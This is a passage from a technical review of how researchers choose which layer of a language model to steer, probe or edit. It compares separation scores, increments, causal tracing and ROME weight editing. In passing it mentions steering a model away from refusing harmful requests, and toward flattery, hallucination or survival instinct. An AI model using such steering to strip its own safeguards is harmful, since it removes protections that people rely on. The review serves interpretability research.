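Billa attributes the probe's high accuracy to the size of Gemma's vectors, whose 2,304 entries give a probe enough freedom to separate almost any two groups. That can't fully explain the accuracy, because Billa scored the probe on prompts it hadn't trained on. Uneven groups may have contributed. The steering target for sequences was "November", the answer to only 10 of 433 prompts. If the probe had to separate those 10 from the rest, answering "not November" every time would have scored 98%. A probe can also pick up the answer in early layers from the words of the prompt, as Leung's sentiment probe did at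 the embedding. The 93% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but steering still failed, whatever the reason for the high accuracy.

It helps to distinguish two kinds of level. A trained probe can rely on directions that the model never uses, whereas a high logit-lens score means that the state already favors the right token. Billa's argument for why this should predict steering is short. If C stands for the output layer, including its normalization step, then adding a vector d to the state h gives approximately

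C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering works if C(d) gives the target token a high score. This condition assumes that the remaining layers pass d along unchanged, like setting a to 1 in the toy model, so it is most plausible near the end of the network. It also explains why odd against even, one of the exceptions, had almost no steering effect despite a moderate peak accuracy of 0.27. C(d) ranked the word "odd" below 13,000th place.

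A more sensitive method of reading a network's layers can be worse at identifying where to steer. Billa also tried the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, which detects answers two to five layers earlier. Steering at the layer where it peaked gave 8% of the best steering effect on analogies, 47% on sequences and slightly below zero on arithmetic, though the peak did match the best layer for geography. For most tasks, the correction seems to reveal information that later layers still have to convert before it affects the output.

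Billa's attempt to steer Gemma from London toward Paris shows the practical difference most clearly. Steering at the middle layer, a common default where linear accuracy was zero, didn't change the completions. When Billa steered at layer 22, where linear accuracy was still only 0.20, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same thing happened in a smaller OLMo model.

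All of this depends on a single correct token, but no one token stands for flattery or a tendency to make things up. When Billa steered a small Llama model away from refusing harmful requests, he had to measure how well the refusal direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Separation scores

The most direct score of this kind is the discriminability index, d′. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it to explain why some datasets produce better steering vectors than others. They draw a line through the two group averages, project every activation onto it, and calculate

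d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's positions on the line. If the averages are 2 units apart and the groups have a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. It differs from Henry's score in that it ignores scatter in every other direction. That is a limitation for the argument from accuracy, because scatter in the other directions is what tilts the estimated vector.

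Braun's follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found across 36 datasets that those with a higher d′ were easier to steer. Like Billa's result for concept families, this doesn't settle which layer to use. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, on the ICML 2026 conference site) reported that d′ identified the best layer for five behaviors in Gemma-2-9B. The same team then tested two more models and free-form text in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026).

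The behaviors were flattery, an instinct for survival, preferring quick rewards, hallucination and accepting correction. For each one, the researchers extracted vectors from 300 multiple-choice examples. A full search covered 22 layers and five steering strengths, or 110 runs. They compared it with trying the five strengths only at the layer with the highest d′, and with trying them at the top three layers and keeping whichever did best on 50 validation questions. The score for each rule was the share of the best possible improvement that it recovered:

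(accuracy at chosen layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at best layer − unsteered accuracy)

The highest layer recovered a median of 83% with five runs, and the top three recovered 97% with fifteen. Results varied widely by behavior. On Gemma, steering toward quick rewards at the peak raised accuracy from 24% to 98%, matching the full search. On Llama, steering toward hallucination at the peak raised accuracy only from 36% to 48%, while the best layer reached 80%. For flattery on Llama, steering at the peak lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%.

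For free-form answers, a language model judged how strongly each reply showed the behavior, and the researchers excluded settings that made too many replies incoherent. How well d′ worked then depended on which tokens supplied the activations:

| Source of the activations | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
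| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The layer where a behavior separates best depends on the tokens used to measure it, as well as on the model and the behavior. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) recommends using activations from the end of the prompt to find promising layers, but averaging activations over the response to build the steering vector.

The top-three rule still needs steered runs to choose among the candidates, so the 83% for the single top layer is a cleaner test of the peak. But that figure is hard to interpret. Hundia and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 31, because earlier studies had found steering weaker outside that range. This excluded some of the layers most likely to combine good separation with poor steering. They also didn't compare the rule with a fixed middle layer or a random one, so it's unclear how much of the 83% an engineer could get without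 calculating d′.

Some engineers want to steer at several layers at once, where a full search quickly becomes impractical. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses separation as a filter and steers at every layer where the vector, used as a classifier, scores above 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure called F1. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, rank the layers by a sum of two terms instead:

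score = D + C

D is discriminability, the share of the variance along the steering direction that comes from the difference between the groups. C is consistency, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each matched pair. A layer scores well if the groups are far apart and most pairs differ in the same direction.

D isn't really a new measurement. With groups of equal size and the same activations, it works out to

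D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so it ranks layers in the same order as d′. But it can't exceed 1, and it flattens out. Doubling d′ from 5 to 10 only raises D from 0.86 to 0.96. When many layers separate the groups well, fairly small differences in consistency can therefore decide the ranking. Sun and colleagues report better alignment with the target behavior than existing strategies gave, at almost no extra cost, because the method reuses the activations from which the vectors were built.

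### A score that favors spread-out differences

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that separation is the wrong thing to measure. A difference-of-means vector is the average of many differences, one for each matched pair. TopoSteer treats these differences as points, rescales each coordinate to a common spread, and connects the points with the shortest possible network of lines, called a minimum spanning tree. The layer's score is the total length of this tree, so a layer scores higher when the differences vary more from pair to pair.

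They prove that this score and discriminability can rank layers in opposite orders. Hold the two group averages fixed and multiply all the scatter around them by σ. The length of the tree is then multiplied by σ as well, while discriminability becomes

D(σ) = B / (B + σ²W)

where B and W are the original between-group and within-group variation along the steering direction. If B equals W, doubling the scatter doubles TopoSteer's score and cuts D from 0.5 to 0.2. The proof compares versions of a single layer, and it doesn't show which ranking is better for steering. The argument from accuracy would favor the layer with less scatter.

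Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested the scores on six yes-or-no persona tasks, such as conscientiousness, with about 700 pairs for extraction and 100 examples for evaluation. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model gives the answer that fits the persona when steered at one layer. The last row shows a variant of TopoSteer that uses only the direction of each difference, not its length.

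| Choice of layer | Llama-3B | Llama-8B | Qwen-3B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.7 | 77.6 | 64.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 75.3 |
| Random | 70.5 | 80.0 | 63.9 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 76.6 |
| Highest discriminability | 72.8 | 79.7 | 61.1 | 85.9 | 82.8 | 76.5 |
| LayerNavigator | 73.8 | 81.3 | 64.3 | 85.6 | 83.4 | 77.7 |
| TopoSteer | 72.8 | 83.4 | 64.9 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
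| TopoSteer, direction only | 72.8 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 79.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing the layer with the highest discriminability did no better on average than choosing at random. This is hard to reconcile with Hundia and colleagues' success using d′. One likely reason for the difference is that Hundia and colleagues tuned the steering strength at each layer, while Nguyen and colleagues used the same multiplier everywhere. A layer that needs stronger steering would perform poorly under a fixed multiplier. The models and tasks also differed.

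TopoSteer's advantage over LayerNavigator is uneven. Across budgets of one, two and three layers, the direction-only variant beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four. The plain version, the one the proof covers, won seven and lost seven. Much of the variant's lead comes from Qwen-3B. For conscientiousness on that model, the variant selected layers 33 to 35 and the probability of the right answer was 85%, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and the probability was 52%. Nguyen and colleagues plot one case for Llama-8B in which the pair differences spread out with depth, so TopoSteer may succeed partly because it chooses later layers, as seems to have happened with Henry's settled directions.

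Nguyen and colleagues also compared the plain version of TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which learns where to steer from the results of actual steering runs. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% against TopoSteer's 78.9%, but took about 16 minutes instead of 8. The higher average is a reason to choose where to steer by testing, if an engineer has the extra time.

### When the prompts change

Choosing by separation could also be fragile, because the chosen layer depends on the prompts used to extract the activations. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested this by altering those prompts with synonyms, small spelling changes and substituted words, then rebuilding the vectors and rerunning LayerNavigator. They report that the selected layer moved by up to 17 positions, and some of their detailed results show average shifts as large as 20.

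The largest shifts came from vectors built with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. This may not be the direction that separates the groups. For difference-of-means vectors, the average shift was between 0.7 and 6.7 layers across the three models and three personas that Le and Le present in most detail. On the original prompts, the layer LayerNavigator selected for these vectors was within two layers of the true best in eight of nine cases and 23 layers away in the ninth.

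The rewordings were also much harsher than ordinary variation, because Le and Le used software to search for changes that would make steering fail while keeping the meaning similar. An engineer who extracts a vector from carefully written prompts wouldn't normally face such rewordings.

Still, a peak that shifts little when prompts are reworded isn't necessarily at the right layer. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the conscientiousness prompts moved LayerNavigator's choice by an average of 3 layers, but its distance from the true best layer grew from 1 to 15. The best layer must therefore have moved by at least 11 layers on average, and the separation score didn't reflect that move. Distance in layers can overstate how much worse the choice became if steering works about equally well over a wide range of layers.

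Le and Le didn't run the same test on the largest change, but it is noisier than the peak, so there is little reason to expect it to be more stable.

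## The case for choosing the largest change

A high score at layer 20 may be due to what layer 5 wrote to the residual stream. Because that information persists, the score can stay high through many later layers that contribute nothing to the behavior. The change in score across a layer excludes whatever was already there. On this view, researchers who want to know which layer contributed most to the behavior should look for the largest increase, regardless of where the score peaks.

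In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) apply this argument to grammar. They reason that if a model analyzes a sentence in stages, each stage should be located at the layer where its information first appears, however many later layers retain it. The same reasoning applies to training. A high score at a late checkpoint may come from much earlier data, so some attribution methods add up changes in loss from step to step.

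Sometimes nearly all of the accuracy measured at a layer is carried over from earlier layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers at every layer of 25 models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, to identify a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural. In most of the languages they tested, linear classifiers were between 90% and 100% accurate from the first layers to the last. The highest point on such a flat curve is almost no evidence of where the model worked out the inflection. The classifiers identified a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") best in the earliest layers, and accuracy then declined, in one model from about 90% to 30%.

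The argument for choosing the largest change is stronger for ablation than for steering. An engineer who plans to ablate one layer's write needs to know what that layer contributed, and in the toy model with a = 1, removing the write with the largest increment changed the output most. Steering adds something new to the state, so which layer wrote the existing contents matters much less.

### Two ways to summarize BERT

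*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, is an early and influential use of increments. BERT is a 2018 Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech first, then parsed the grammar, and later identified who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues tested eight tasks of this kind on the 24-layer BERT-large and reported that information for them appeared in roughly the pipeline's order.

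They summarized each task with two figures. For the center of gravity, they trained a classifier on a weighted average of all the layers' states and let the training choose the weights s(ℓ), which add up to one:

center of gravity = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + 24·s(24)

For the expected layer, they trained a series of classifiers, each able to read one more layer than the classifier before it. If Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

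expected layer = (1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + 24·Δ(24)) / (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(24))

The center of gravity is closer to a level, because a layer can earn a large weight for information that it merely received. The expected layer is an average position of the increments. The two figures can even put tasks in opposite orders, as they do for labeling the grammatical link between two words and for classifying how two things are related, for example as cause and effect:

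| Task | Center of gravity | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 13.75 | 5.69 |
| Relations between things | 12.83 | 9.40 |

Grammatical links come about one layer later than relations when measured by center of gravity, but almost four layers earlier when measured by expected layer, which is the order we would expect from the pipeline.

Most of the support for the pipeline comes from the increments. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) measured how closely the expected layer and the center of gravity each followed the pipeline's order across the eight tasks. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer, which is calculated from the increments, and 0.319 for the center of gravity. With only eight tasks, a correlation of 0.319 is indistinguishable from no relationship.

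### What the average hides

Niu and colleagues nevertheless reject the pipeline reading, and they mainly criticize the expected layer. Suppose a score gains 6 points at layer 1, 2 points at layer 2 and 2 points at layer 12. The expected layer is (6 + 4 + 24)/10 = 3.4, although the score didn't change at layer 3 or 4. A small late gain shifts the average a lot because the formula multiplies it by a large layer number, which is why Niu and colleagues call the result a "layer torque".

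The gains in BERT-large were concentrated much earlier than the averages imply. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. The expected layer of 9.40 for relations is therefore more than five layers after that task's largest gain.

A high expected layer may instead mean that the gains are spread out. If each of the 24 layers added the same amount, the expected layer would be 12.5. Niu and colleagues found that tasks later in the pipeline had more evenly spread gains, with a correlation of magnitude 0.869, nearly as strong as the one for the expected layer. They conclude that the data fit the pipeline no better than they fit a model that handles grammar and meaning in parallel at many depths. They had to read the ranking of the gains from unlabeled charts, so their analysis of individual layers is somewhat rough.

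This criticism applies to averaging the increments, and an engineer could avoid it by choosing the largest one instead. But that rule would select layer 1 for six quite different tasks, so it would do little to distinguish them.

The peak layers don't support a pipeline from syntax to meaning either. Niu and colleagues also reexamined Jawahar and colleagues' 2019 results for a 12-layer BERT. Accuracy peaked between layers 6 and 9 on all three tasks labeled as syntax and on four of the five labeled as meaning. For recognizing tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

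Some of the increments are also negative. Scores in the cumulative series sometimes fell when a layer was added, although the classifier should never do worse, since it could ignore the new layer. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the extra layer makes the classifier overfit. Negative increments can make the average meaningless. A gain of 10 points at layer 2 followed by a loss of 2 at layer 12 gives an expected layer of (20 − 24)/8, or −0.5.

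De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found similar falls when they tested a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one on four tasks. Both models roughly reproduced the pipeline's order. The researchers also trained ordinary probes that each read a single layer. At some layers, the single-layer score fell while the cumulative score rose. Those layers must have made some new information available and other information harder to read, so the change in the single-layer score was the net result of a gain and a loss.

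De Vries and colleagues then looked at part-of-speech tagging word by word. All 26 probes (13 per model) tagged 85% of the words correctly, so they concentrated on the 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. Nouns became easy to recognize early, while verbs continued to improve for several more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognize in the later layers. A layer where overall accuracy hardly changed could have improved the tagging of verbs and worsened that of adjectives. An engineer interested in one kind of error would do better to plot the increments for that error alone.

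### Comparing a layer with what came before

Subtracting accuracies can mislead when a layer both adds and loses information. Suppose a probe on the embedding identifies the part of speech of 90 words out of 100, and the other 10 are ambiguous without context. A probe on a later layer identifies all 10 ambiguous words but misses 15 of the easy ones. Its accuracy is 85%, which is 5 points below the embedding's, even though the later layer resolved every ambiguous word.

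Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by letting the probe read the baseline as well. If B is the baseline and h(ℓ) the state at layer ℓ, the measurement is

score of a probe on B and h(ℓ) together − score of a probe on B alone

In the example, the baseline and the layer together identify all 100 words, so the layer's contribution is +10. Information that is missing from the layer but still present in the baseline no longer reduces the layer's contribution.

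The first test of the method used ELMo, an older language model with an embedding and two further layers. The scores below show how many bits each layer takes off a probe's uncertainty beyond what the embedding already does.

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
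| Grammatical links | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Earlier researchers concluded that ELMo's first layer holds more grammatical information than its second. The first layer still holds more under the conditional measure, but the gap for part of speech falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

The change was larger in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. With simple subtraction, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers. The conditional measure showed that only the information already in the embedding faded, while information the model derived from context lasted into much deeper layers. For grammatical links, the differences between layers shrank, and for named entities and sentiment, the results stayed the same.

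Hewitt and colleagues always use the embedding as the baseline. This removes the embedding's contribution, but a score at layer 10 still includes everything that layers 1 to 9 added. Their finding that information remains readable in deep layers therefore doesn't mean that deep layers produced it.

Kunz and Kuhlmann made the comparison local by using the previous layer as the baseline:

accuracy on h(ℓ) and h(ℓ−1) together − accuracy on h(ℓ−1) alone

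They tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, on two pairs of tasks. The first pair was tagging words used as their most common part of speech and tagging words used as a less common one, such as "run" in "a long run", if "run" is usually a verb. The second pair was finding a word's parent (the word it depends on grammatically) and finding its grandparent (the parent's parent). They expected the second task in each pair to emerge deeper in the network. The table gives the layer where each measure was highest, averaged over the seven models.

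| Measure | Common tag | Uncommon tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Conditional on embedding | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Increment in accuracy | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Conditional on previous layer | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Tagging accuracy peaks near the middle of the network, but the first three layers accounted for about 76% of all the positive gains on average. Accuracy on uncommon tags peaks later than accuracy on common ones, but its largest change comes earlier, probably because uncommon tags need context and the first layer is the first to provide any.

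Conditioning on the previous layer gave almost the same answer as plain subtraction, so an engineer loses little by using subtraction, the simpler method, at least for these tasks.

Later layers may make the information more robust or easier for other components to use without raising accuracy much, because accuracy is capped at 100% and a large early gain leaves little room for improvement. The largest change in accuracy shows where the task becomes mostly solvable for a probe, which may be well before the model can use the answer.

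The results also varied widely between models. Layer 1 contributed 44% of the gain for common tags in Finnish and nothing in German or Turkish. Kunz and Kuhlmann take this as a reason to doubt both the orderings and probing more generally. A feature's apparent location might also come from the way researchers extract a word's vector and not from the model, so *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares three extraction methods on 58 features of word meaning in 10 models.

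### Splitting a logit into writes

A probe isn't the only way to measure an increment. Since the layers' writes add up in the logits, researchers can also divide a logit among the layers. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write the logit of a token as

logit = u·h(0) + (sum of u·att(ℓ) over all layers) + (sum of u·mlp(ℓ) over all layers)

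Here u is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, and att(ℓ) and mlp(ℓ) are the vectors that layer ℓ's attention and MLP add to the residual stream. The term u·h(0) is the embedding's contribution.

This formula leaves out the normalization before the output layer, which rescales the final state by a number σ that depends on the state's size. Holding σ fixed at its value from the actual run makes the normalization easy to include. Every term is then divided by the same σ, the model's other fixed scaling factors go into u, and the terms add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant that no layer affects. The increment at layer ℓ is then the combined contribution of its two writes. This isn't true of an ordinary logit lens, because it normalizes each intermediate state by that state's own size.

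Splitting a logit among the layers is often more informative when applied to the difference between two tokens' logits. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. Ferrando and colleagues divided this difference among the layers, then divided each contribution from attention among the words it came from. This traced the preference for "has" to "report", the singular subject, even though the plural "Impressionists" comes right before the verb.

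They also found that attention tended to change the difference most at the layers where this method pointed to the grammatically relevant word. This is some of the better evidence that large changes mark layers that contribute to the behavior, since the model was using the right word there. In one set of agreement examples in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, large changes occurred at layers 28, 35 and 40. Picking only the largest would have missed at least two layers that appear to play a similar role.

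The split accounts exactly for one run, but it doesn't exactly predict the effect of ablating a write, partly because of normalization. Suppose three writes contribute 2, 6 and 4 before normalization and the divisor σ is 4. The logit is then 12/4 = 3, and the middle write's share is 6/4 = 1.5. Removing that write also makes the final state shorter. If σ falls to 3 as a result, the new logit is 6/3 = 2, so the logit drops by 1 instead of 1.5.

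A more serious limitation is that the split includes only what each write adds directly to the output and leaves out how later layers respond to it. It overstates the contribution of a write that later layers reduce, as in the toy model with a = 0.5, and understates that of early layers that act mainly through later ones, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama.

### The effect of a prompt, layer by layer

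Researchers are less likely to be confused by downstream layers if they separate what a layer adds from what it passes on. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) do this for prompts that tell a model to adopt a trait, such as flattering the user. They generate a response with the instruction in place, then compare the model's states on that response in two ways.

The accumulated effect at layer ℓ is the difference between the states with the instruction and the states without it. It includes everything that happened from layer 1 to layer ℓ. To get the local effect, they feed layer ℓ the states that earlier layers have already steered, but replace the states at the instruction's own tokens with states from an unsteered run. The change this makes to layer ℓ's output is what the layer itself took from the instruction. It follows from these definitions that

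accumulated effect at ℓ = (what layer ℓ makes of the effect it received) + (local effect at ℓ)

This is the toy model's equation, x(ℓ) = a·x(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ), with vectors as the quantities. The local effect corresponds to the write u, so it is a cleaner measure of a layer's own contribution than the change in the accumulated effect.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured the local and accumulated effects in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for three traits: evil, flattery and hallucination. The local effect alternated between high and low with depth, and at some layers the instruction had almost no local effect except at the first few tokens of the question. They then compared the curves with the layers used for steering, which they credit to a 2025 study of persona vectors by Chen and colleagues. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and trait, the steering layer was either the last layer with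 a high local effect or the one right after it. The accumulated effect started to level off at about the same depth.

This match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than 8 out of 9 would normally be. Heyman and Vandeputte noticed the pattern after the steering layers were known, and they give no threshold for a "high" local effect. They also state that Chen and colleagues didn't evaluate Llama-3.2-3B, so three of the nine steering layers (layer 16 for each trait in that model) can't have come from that study. At least five of the other six match, but those six aren't independent, because the curves within each model looked much the same for all three traits. The steering layer for Llama-3.1-8B was also 16 for all three, while for Qwen it was 20 for two traits and 16 for hallucination.

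The result also supports a different rule, choosing the last large change. The local effects grew in absolute size toward the later layers, so the largest one could easily be deeper than the layer used for steering. Suppose five layers have local effects of 5, 1, 4, 0.2 and 0.1, all in the same direction, and each layer passes on what it receives. The accumulated effects are 5, 6, 10, 10.2 and 10.3. The largest change is at layer 1, the last large change is at layer 3, and the peak is at layer 5.

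Steering at layer 3 makes sense in this example because a vector taken there contains 97% of the final effect and still has two layers left to act on, while a vector taken at layer 1 contains less than half. Heyman and Vandeputte similarly note that steering at one layer can fully reproduce a prompt's effect only if later layers take nothing more from the prompt. An engineer would use the increments to find this layer but would choose it because the level is nearly complete.

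Stopping at the start of the plateau isn't always best, since Billa's similar rule of steering at 90% of peak accuracy did clearly worse than steering at the peak on two of five tasks. Henry's failed prediction about the middle of a concept's formation is also easier to understand if the effect must be nearly complete first.

Another option is to steer at every layer, using the increment at each one. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one kind of steering to imitate a prompt's accumulated effect at a single layer and another to imitate its local effects throughout the network. Some versions used the same strength at every token, and others varied it by token. The table shows how strongly the responses expressed the trait, out of 100, when they were as coherent as the prompted responses.

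| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| One layer, same strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, adjusted strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, same strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, adjusted strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Steering at all layers was far more effective, and the version with adjusted strength beat the prompt on all three models. On a separate test of formatting instructions, the best all-layer version with adjusted strength beat its single-layer counterpart on three of four models.

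These gains are consistent with a prompt acting through many separate writes, but they could also come from the all-layer methods having many more trained parameters and intervening at more layers. A fairer test of the increments would be to steer only at the layers with large local effects and compare the result with steering at the same number of other layers.

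## The case for testing interventions instead, and what weight editing showed

Supporters of the third view want comparisons like that one before anyone acts on a curve. The strict form of this view is that an engineer should try the planned intervention in several places and measure the result.

Under a milder version of the view, researchers could instead run one general-purpose intervention, map where it has the largest effects, and use the map to decide where to make a different, permanent change. Engineers who edit facts in a model's weights had chosen their layers this way, so weight editing became the best-known test of the method, which did badly.

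### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the internal states a model relies on when it recalls a fact. It is a form of activation patching that takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and answers "Seattle". The experimenter saves every internal state.
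2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one state, at one layer and one token position, with its clean copy. The later layers then run as usual.

The tracing effect is how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back in the restored run. Repeating that run for every layer and position produces a map of the effect.

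Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalled correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected, since the answer is computed from them. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had large effects, which was surprising. A single restored state there, at layer 15, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

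Restoring a whole state roughly tests the level of a signal at that layer, while restoring only the layer's MLP output is closer to testing the increment that layer adds. Both effects also depend on how much later layers amplify or weaken what was restored.

Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive MLPs at a time. This recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same position. They concluded that the information builds up over many layers. Each point on their MLP map shows the joint effect of restoring ten MLPs, so the map can't isolate the effect of one layer.

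They also restored whole states while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean early state seems to help mainly because later MLPs use it to look up the answer.

### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues then built an editing method, ROME, which changes one matrix in one MLP. They treat the matrix W as a lookup table. An input vector k, the key, identifies the subject, and the output Wk is what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the keys from several short texts ending in "Space Needle" to get k\*. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

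W(new) = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

and C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, and C limits the disturbance to other keys.

ROME optimizes v\* through all the later layers, so it finds a vector that produces the edited fact given how those layers process it. ROME could therefore succeed at a layer that had little to do with the original fact.

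When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and positions, it worked best on average at the last token of the subject. Edits carried over to reworded prompts best at layer 18, close to where tracing effects were largest. They took this to confirm that they had found where the facts are stored. But they had compared two averages, which can match even when tracing a particular fact doesn't help in deciding where to edit it. This would happen if most facts trace to the middle layers and edits work well there for some unrelated reason.

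### Checking fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts it could complete correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues that pairs each true answer with a false one for the editing method to insert.

For each fact, they traced the MLPs in windows of five layers. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

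rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means the model became certain of it.

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, and MEMIT, a later method, spreads the edit over several layers in the same region. For many facts, the tracing effect was largest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 still had an average rewrite score of 99% for those facts, though they should have gone badly if tracing were a good guide.

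The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse where tracing suggested the fact was stored. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

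Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer doing worse than the others, since ROME averaged more than 96% at every other layer. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variance for tracing to explain. Success on reworded prompts is a better test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance there. Tracing alone explained 0.1%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 30.3%. There may be some real relationship between tracing and editing success, but it's far too weak to use for choosing a layer.

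To test whether this result arose because most facts are so spread out that any edit hits part of them, Hase and colleagues looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

### Making the edit more like the tracing

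ROME inserts a new answer, whereas tracing measures recall of the old one. Hase and colleagues thought this mismatch might explain the result, so they tried four other editing tasks. They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and ordinary fine-tuning of five layers. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained, as a range across these four methods, and the most that tracing added for any of them.

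| Task | Goal of the edit | Explained by layer | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Produce a false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave in the corrupted run | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
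| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which is nearly the same problem as causal tracing, with the same noisy input and target. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. Fact forcing also has no obvious practical use. The result for erasure is more discouraging, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with removing it.

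Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly guessed that any of the middle MLPs could hold any given fact.

These results count against the substitute but not against the strict version of the third view. Causal tracing is itself an intervention, but it failed to predict the effect of a different intervention, editing the weights. Trying the edit at each layer did show which layers work, and it didn't take long. On a single GPU, editing all 652 facts at eight layers took about eight hours per method, while tracing them took about twelve.

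Testing interventions directly still requires deciding what counts as success. Hase and colleagues also measured whether an edit damaged the model's other knowledge about the subject, for example by making it describe an island as a university campus. Edits to later layers generally did less of this damage, which was mostly the reverse of the pattern on the other measures. Including this measure in the overall score moved the best region to edit slightly toward the middle of the network and made the differences between layers smaller.

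### The best edit at a random location

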